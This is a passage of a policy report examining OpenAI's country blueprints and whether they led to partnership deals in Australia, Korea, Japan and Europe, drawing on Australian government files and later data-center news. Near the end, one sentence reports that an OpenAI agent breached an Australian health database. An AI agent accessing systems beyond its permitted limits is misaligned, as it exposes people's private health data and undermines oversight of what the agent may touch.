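In the US edition, OpenAI asks the government to ensure that AI can learn from "universal, publicly available information, just like humans do". Publicly available information can still be under copyright, as with a newspaper article on an open website. OpenAI would also protect creators from "unauthorized digital replicas". This would help a singer whose voice is cloned, but creators would not be paid for training data under that protection. OpenAI's main argument is that developers in other countries ignore intellectual property, so if American developers held back, only their foreign competitors would benefit from the material. That may be true of some competitors, but by the same reasoning a company would be excused from any rule that a foreign rival breaks.

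American courts decide whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work under fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission, depending on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that fair use was critical to American leadership in AI. The administration's AI Action Plan that July made no recommendation on copyright. By then two federal judges in California had ruled on Anthropic's and Meta's use of books for training. Both companies won on the training itself, but the judge in Anthropic's case held that it had no right to build a library of pirated copies, and the judge in Meta's case warned that training without permission would often be illegal.

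The Australian request is one line: "Update and modernise copyright law to accelerate AI development". It comes at the end of a table about data centers, below water supply. Australia has no general fair use rule, so this could mean adopting one, or creating a narrower exception for text and data mining, which would let developers copy works for training without permission. The Productivity Commission had raised the narrower exception in August 2025, and writers and musicians protested. On 26 October the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled it out and asked a group of copyright experts to consider a paid licensing system instead.

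This refusal has a limited effect on OpenAI because copyright law is territorial. If a company trains its models in Texas, the copying it does there is governed mainly by American law. The refusal matters more for Australia's hopes of hosting training, which OpenAI encouraged elsewhere in the same paper. The EU has tried to apply its rules to training abroad by requiring developers who sell models in the EU to respect European copyright opt-outs wherever they train.

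Since 2019, Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act has let developers use works for data analysis, including AI training, unless this would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. OpenAI advises Japan to "maintain and develop" its flexible copyright rules, write more specific guidelines, and promote the result abroad as a "Japan model" that balances innovation with protection for creators.

OpenAI gave this advice while it was facing complaints in Japan about copyright. On 30 September 2025 it released Sora 2, a video generator, and users quickly made many videos of well-known anime and game characters. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister responsible for intellectual property strategy, said on 10 October that the government had asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright. The blueprint came out twelve days later. Within another week, the Content Overseas Distribution Association, a trade group for Japanese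 publishers and studios, demanded that OpenAI stop training on its members' works without permission. It also objected to making copyright owners opt out, because Japanese law generally requires permission in advance. By then, Altman had promised rights holders more control over their characters.

Japan could act against Sora without changing Article 30-4, the copyright exception OpenAI praised, because the exception covers training and a video that reproduces a protected character can still infringe. The trade group also argued that the copying during training may itself be illegal when the output closely resembles particular works. If the courts or the government accepted that argument, the exception would be much narrower.

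### What sovereign AI means

In the Korean edition, OpenAI loosely defines digital sovereignty as a nation's ability to control its own data, technology and infrastructure, but few arrangements give a country control of all three.

| Arrangement | Who runs it | Whose model | What the country still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with data kept in the country | OpenAI | OpenAI's | OpenAI's continued service |
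| OpenAI's model in a locally governed data center | A local operator | OpenAI's | The license and new versions |
| Open-weight model on government servers | The government | A developer's, but the government keeps a copy | New versions |
| Model trained at home | A domestic company | Its own | Usually imported chips |

OpenAI asks the EU to define "sovereign-compatible operating models". These are locally governed environments with clear specifications for oversight and control that would still give access to frontier AI. OpenAI offers its German partnership as an example. In Australia it recommends "sovereign compute", but names "global AI model developers (e.g. OpenAI)" as the typical customers for training capacity. It also suggests "data embassies", where Australia would store and process data for neighboring countries.

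OpenAI goes furthest toward accepting domestic models in Korea, where its dual-track strategy leaves areas tied to national security to those models. The second track, partnerships with foreign developers, would begin in a few fields and expand gradually. For instance, an assistant could help small exporters with customs paperwork, and hospitals could use AI for documentation first and later for work closer to clinical decisions.

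OpenAI bases its case for this on cost, speed and access. It notes that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had committed up to $364 billion to AI in fiscal 2025, about three times what Korea's government and its private partners had pledged for the president's entire five-year term. It argues that waiting for a domestic model to catch up would hurt exporters whose competitors use better ones, and that small firms can't afford to build their own systems. OpenAI also cites the UK's Council for Science and Technology, which advised the government to seek access to leading technology for British start-ups through trade agreements.

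Naver, Korea's largest search company and the developer of the HyperCLOVA X models, has long argued against relying on foreign AI models. Ha Jung-woo, who led Naver's AI research before becoming the president's senior AI adviser in June 2025, has warned that a country without its own models will depend on foreign companies for an essential technology. Kim Yu-won, the head of Naver Cloud, said in 2025 that putting a Korean brand on imported technology does not make it sovereign AI. In January 2026 the science ministry dropped Naver's team from the national competition to build a sovereign model because its entry used a trained component from the Chinese company Alibaba.

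OpenAI's division of the market is a problem for companies like Naver. It leaves them a protected area, but security agencies are a small group of customers. OpenAI proposes foreign partnerships for schools, hospitals and small firms, where a developer earns the money and gets the experience to improve its next model. Korean companies may learn from these partnerships, as OpenAI expects, but a company usually learns more from running its own model than from watching someone else's. Korea could get most of the benefit of the second track by opening these fields to foreign and domestic models on equal terms.

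A local data center doesn't solve the separate problem of American jurisdiction. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can order American companies to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a senior legal executive at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never be handed to the US government without France's consent. A local operator that holds the data and the encryption keys can reduce this risk, so the level of protection would depend heavily on the specifications OpenAI wants the EU to write.

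Washington could also restrict the models. In the US edition, OpenAI says that exporting frontier models will help allies develop their own AI ecosystems while "building AI on US technology". The allies' developers would write applications that run on American models. Lehane recounts that in 2026 Altman proposed a US-led forum that would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". A Korean hospital could find that offer acceptable, but for a government that wants sovereignty, it matters more who writes the rules, and OpenAI gives Washington the leading role in writing them.

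## Whether the blueprints led to agreements

If the blueprints led to agreements, the blueprints should have come first. The table lists the dates of both. A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a written statement of shared intent that is usually not binding.

| Country | Blueprint | Agreement | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 January 2025 | ChatGPT for federal agencies for $1, August 2025 | Blueprint |
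| Australia | 30 June 2025 | OpenAI for Australia, 4 December 2025 | Blueprint, by five months |
| South Korea | 23 October 2025 | MoU with the science ministry, and deals with Samsung and SK, 1 October 2025 | Agreement, by 22 days |
| Japan | 22 October 2025 | Collaboration with the Digital Agency, 2 October 2025 | Agreement, by 20 days |
| Estonia | EU edition, April 2025 | ChatGPT in secondary schools, February 2025 | Agreement |
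| Greece | EU edition, April 2025 | OpenAI for Greece, 5 September 2025 | Blueprint |
| Germany | EU edition, April 2025 | OpenAI for Germany, 24 September 2025 | Blueprint |
| Norway | None | Stargate Norway, 31 July 2025 | No blueprint |
| United Arab Emirates | None | Stargate UAE, 22 May 2025 | No blueprint |
| United Kingdom | None | MoU with the government, July 2025 | No blueprint |

The United States is a special case because OpenAI for Countries is for foreign governments. Among the foreign countries with their own blueprint, only Australia had the blueprint before the agreement. Four Australian federal departments have also released emails and briefings about OpenAI under freedom of information law, so Australia is the best test of whether the blueprints led to agreements.

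### Canberra before the blueprint

The federal industry department, DISR, heard about the plan for an Australian blueprint on 13 May 2025, at a meeting with OpenAI and Mandala, the blueprint's co-author. OpenAI had launched OpenAI for Countries six days earlier. On 22 May Amelia Metcalf, a lobbyist working for OpenAI, emailed the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet to request a meeting where Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, could present OpenAI for Countries. She listed what it offered and the investment in Stargate that partner countries would make in return, but did not mention a blueprint. On 28 May she sent a similar request to the industry minister, Tim Ayres.

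Officials scheduled half an hour with Kwon on 3 June. In their briefing, they predicted that he might describe Australia's planned guardrails for high-risk AI as a barrier to investment. They also thought OpenAI might seek Australian money for infrastructure in the United States and press the government to retreat on copyright, privacy and accountability. The department released no minutes that would confirm these predictions. Officials summarized the US blueprint in the same briefing and may have based their predictions on it. If so, the US blueprint was the first to have any effect in Canberra, and it made officials wary.

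OpenAI's requests to Treasury, whose officials also met the company in June, are better documented. OpenAI stressed compute and data centers and wanted faster planning approvals. It asked whether the government wanted digital infrastructure for domestic use or for international partnerships, and how AI developers could take part. It also asked which sectors had priority for training, so that it could target them, and which uses of AI, such as housing or education, mattered most. Answering these questions would cost almost nothing, unlike the backstops and tax incentives in the blueprint, and would help OpenAI decide what to offer.

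### Who saw the text early

Treasury learned about the launch while its information services branch was buying a twelve-month ChatGPT subscription. On 23 June OpenAI emailed back the countersigned order form, gave details of the launch event, and asked whether it could tell journalists or the audience that Treasury was a customer. An official sent the question and an outline of the blueprint to the people who could decide, and replied that afternoon that "the answer is no".

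Treasury released a full text of the blueprint, dated June 2025, with these emails. It appears to be an earlier draft, since it lacks the ten-point action plan. DISR also had an advance copy, under embargo until 1 July. It attached this copy to a 27 June briefing for Ayres, who was due to meet OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, on 30 June. The released emails contain no suggestions from officials for changing the blueprint.

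DISR officials did see uses for the paper. They told Ayres that its remarks on productivity were well timed, because the government had just announced a roundtable on the subject. They also thought OpenAI's ideas about public services could be "a good mechanism to gauge public reaction", since the government had not yet announced its own plan for AI in the public service. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, was to give the keynote at the forum where OpenAI planned to launch the paper.

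The same briefing is the best evidence that work on a partnership began before the blueprint came out, so the blueprint may have helped that work along but can't have started it. DISR already supported "further consideration" of joining OpenAI for Countries, though it redacted its reasons from the released page. In the talking points, officials suggested that Ayres tell OpenAI the department was developing its own proposal, on topics including agriculture, disaster management, education and healthcare.

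OpenAI also had people whom the government knew. Kate Pounder, who was to attend the meeting with Ayres for the company, had run the Tech Council of Australia, the industry's lobby group, when it co-wrote the study behind the A$115 billion forecast. The finance minister, Katy Gallagher, had hosted her at a roundtable on technology in government. With that background, Pounder probably didn't need a policy paper to get a meeting.

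### From the blueprint to the launch

Kwon returned to the subject with ministers in September. Before OpenAI met the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, on 18 September, Treasury advised him that actions from the government's Economic Reform Roundtable might cover "many key themes" of the blueprint. The themes were skills, AI in the public service, infrastructure with clean energy, and Australia's role as a regional hub.

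This overlap probably reflects how conventional the blueprint's advice was more than it reflects OpenAI's influence. The government was already working on similar ideas. Ministers had held consultations on a national AI plan before the May 2025 election, and OpenAI took no part in them, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Investors had raised the same complaints about planning approvals.

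Treasury did not adopt OpenAI's growth forecast either. It warned Chalmers that estimates of the extra annual productivity growth range from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. It then cited the Productivity Commission's figure of A$116 billion over ten years, whereas OpenAI's figure of A$115 billion is for a single year.

Gallagher's briefing for a meeting with Kwon on 19 September included the blueprint as its third attachment. Officials at the Department of Finance, which treated OpenAI mainly as a supplier, summarized the blueprint in two sentences under "Background" and spent far more space on how the government buys software. They noted that the agency in charge of digital purchasing could not discuss upcoming tenders directly with sellers, so OpenAI should watch the public tender websites like other sellers.

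In October OpenAI asked Ayres to launch the second Australian forecast. The forecast's steering committee included NEXTDC, the data center operator that signed an MoU with OpenAI less than two months later. This ties an OpenAI-backed paper to a deal more closely than anything in the files about the blueprint, but it is only suggestive, because NEXTDC was an obvious partner for any company that wanted a data center in Sydney.

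By 9 November, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had written to Kevin Rudd, the Australian ambassador in Washington, that the company would be delighted to have him and the prime minister present if it made an announcement. Rudd passed her message to Ayres and Charlton, whose office arranged a "follow up discussion" with Pounder for 17 November. DISR withheld long runs of pages from this file as confidential or commercially valuable. Those pages may show whether the two sides bargained over terms or whether an official cited the blueprint to argue for the deal.

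In June, Pounder had sent Ayres's office an advance copy of the blueprint. On 1 December, the evening before the National AI Plan was released, Ayres's office sent her a copy of the plan under embargo. Three days later, she sent ministers' offices the final announcement, with the space for a government quote removed.

OpenAI (2025) announced OpenAI for Australia on 4 December (5 December in Sydney). In their joint statement, *$7 billion infrastructure deal to boost AI in Australia*, Charlton, Chalmers and Ayres presented the deal as a success for the National AI Plan and did not mention the blueprint. This omission proves little by itself, because ministers tend to credit their own plans. But it fits the earlier briefings, in which officials treated the blueprint as useful background and never as the reason for a partnership.

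### What the Australian deal contains

The main agreement in Australia is between OpenAI and the company NEXTDC, and the Australian government is not a party to it. NEXTDC's *Building the Next Generation of Sovereign AI infrastructure in Australia* (2025), a notice to the stock exchange, describes a memorandum of understanding to collaborate on a large AI campus at a site called S7 in western Sydney. OpenAI "intends to be an initial offtaker", meaning one of the first customers to rent capacity there, but neither company announced a binding order.

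Federal ministers wrote that the partnership "will see" an A$7 billion data center built, while the NSW Government's *Minns Labor Government welcomes OpenAI's investment to NSW* welcomed a "proposal". "Proposal" was more accurate, since Capital Brief's *NextDC confirms OpenAI partnership on $7.6b Sydney AI data centre build* reported that the site could have 650 megawatts of capacity, subject to further planning.

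The package is also smaller than the one Metcalf described in May. Instead of a national fund, Australian start-ups got mentoring, workshops and up to US$15,000 each in credits for OpenAI's services. The announcement included no special version of ChatGPT for citizens. It didn't commit Australia to invest in Stargate either, although DISR had told Ayres that the program required this.

OpenAI promised to work with three large employers to "upskill" more than 1.2 million workers and small businesses. Coles and Wesfarmers would train their staff, about 233,000 people. The remaining million are small business customers of the Commonwealth Bank, which would make training modules available to them, so the total includes businesses that may not take a course.

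OpenAI called the Australian program its first OpenAI for Countries program in the Asia-Pacific region, but it had already described Korea as the first in the region. Korea had signed an MoU two months earlier, so the claim about Australia holds only if that agreement doesn't count as a program. The label doesn't reliably show which government committed first, or what it committed to.

### Korea and Japan, where the deal came first

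During Altman's visit to Seoul on 1 October 2025, OpenAI signed an MoU with the science ministry and agreed with the Samsung and SK groups to work on memory chips for Stargate and new data centers in Korea. OpenAI released its blueprint for Korea three weeks later, during a visit that also included a follow-up meeting with the ministry.

The paper on Korea could not have led to agreements that were already in place, but it was useful afterward. Korea was trying to build its own frontier models, and the paper's dual-track strategy helped to justify a partnership with an American competitor. OpenAI also used the paper to ask for more such agreements, this time with local governments.

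In Japan, too, an agreement came before the blueprint, though on a smaller scale. On 2 October the Digital Agency, which runs the government's digital services, announced a collaboration that would let public servants use OpenAI's models through Gennai, the agency's internal AI platform. OpenAI asked for much more than this in the blueprint it published on 22 October.

Publication dates don't settle whether the blueprints led to the agreements, since OpenAI could have shown drafts to officials in Seoul and Tokyo, as it did in Canberra. It must have been writing both papers while it negotiated. But a government that has already signed doesn't need a published paper to persuade it, so the papers were more likely meant for other ministries, companies and domestic critics of the deal.

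### Europe and the countries without a blueprint

In February 2025, Estonia agreed to bring ChatGPT Edu, the version for schools and universities, to its secondary schools. Greece signed a similar memorandum of understanding in September, which also offered support for small firms and start-ups. The first EU blueprint came out between the two agreements, but the Estonian deal was the obvious model for the Greek one.

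OpenAI for Germany is an agreement with the software company SAP to offer OpenAI's models to the German public sector through Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that uses Microsoft's technology. OpenAI used the deal to support a later paper, the second EU edition.

Norway is not in the EU, so neither European edition addressed it. Stargate Norway was a plan by the British company Nscale and the Norwegian investor Aker for a data center, with OpenAI as a customer.

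The Emirati deal came two weeks after the launch of OpenAI for Countries and is the closest to the original offer. The partners planned to begin with a 200-megawatt data center in 2026. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet wrote that for every dollar invested at home, the UAE would invest another in OpenAI's infrastructure in the United States. Officials at the department and at DISR also believed that every resident would get free access to ChatGPT Plus. OpenAI's announcement had promised only to make ChatGPT available nationwide, so Australian ministers and senior officials were weighing the program partly on a mistaken understanding of its terms.

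Britain signed an MoU with OpenAI in July 2025. Britain would explore data center investment and the use of AI in public services, and OpenAI would share technical information with the UK AI Security Institute. The Australian finance department noted that the MoU was non-binding and non-exclusive, so Britain could sign similar ones with OpenAI's competitors. In February 2026 OpenAI also launched a program in India, again without a national blueprint. OpenAI seems to have found partners where there were money, sites and interested governments.

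### The data centers in 2026

An MoU lets either side change its mind easily, and several of the Stargate projects abroad have slowed or changed. In April 2026, OpenAI paused Stargate UK, citing energy costs and regulation. It had announced the data center project with Nscale and the chipmaker Nvidia the previous September. Also in April 2026, Microsoft took over capacity in Norway that Nscale had planned for OpenAI.

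The Korean data centers were still under discussion almost a year after the announcement. At a press conference on 9 September, the head of OpenAI Korea, Kim Kyung-hoon, said the talks with Samsung and SK were "taking longer than expected" (Shin, 2026, *Enterprise ChatGPT Use Surges 28-Fold in a Year*). He said AI had advanced so quickly that the data center they envisaged in October 2025 was no longer the one they needed. This explanation is plausible, but it would apply to almost any data center planned a year ahead.

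OpenAI's sales in Korea grew before the data centers there were built. The number of ChatGPT Enterprise users in the country had grown about 28-fold in a year, and Kim called Samsung Electronics' use of ChatGPT one of the largest deployments in the world. Korean customers could already store their data in the country, but OpenAI was still looking for local partners with enough chips to run its models there.

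NEXTDC's S7 site in Sydney was still being planned in August 2026. RTTNews' *NEXTDC Signs MoU With OpenAI To Develop AI Infrastructure In Sydney* had reported that the first phase was scheduled for the second half of 2027. NEXTDC's *FY26 Record Results and Record FY27 Growth Guidance* (2026) listed the site under "planning works" and did not include it in the 537 megawatts the company had in development. NEXTDC expected work on another Sydney site, S5, to start by June 2027 but gave no start date for S7, so the original schedule now looks hard to meet.

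NEXTDC's order book held 565 megawatts of contracted capacity that the company had yet to start billing for. The MoU was not part of that figure, because NEXTDC counts only binding contracts. The company also had demand from other customers, and in April 2026 it signed a long-term lease with an unnamed large cloud customer at S4, another of its Sydney sites.

S7 may also face stricter rules than those projects. The federal and New South Wales governments were proposing new requirements for data centers that connect to the grid. NEXTDC told investors that the requirements would not affect its operating sites or contracted capacity, but S7 is neither operating nor contracted. In September OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had breached an Australian health database in June. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system database* (2026) reported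 that the incident had increased scrutiny of data center approvals and that new AI laws could begin in 2027.

That same month, OpenAI signed a multi-year agreement with the Australian developer Firmus for dedicated computing capacity at two sites in Malaysia, with OpenAI as an anchor customer (Wang, 2026, *OpenAI taps Firmus for Malaysia data center capacity*). OpenAI has not published a blueprint for Malaysia.
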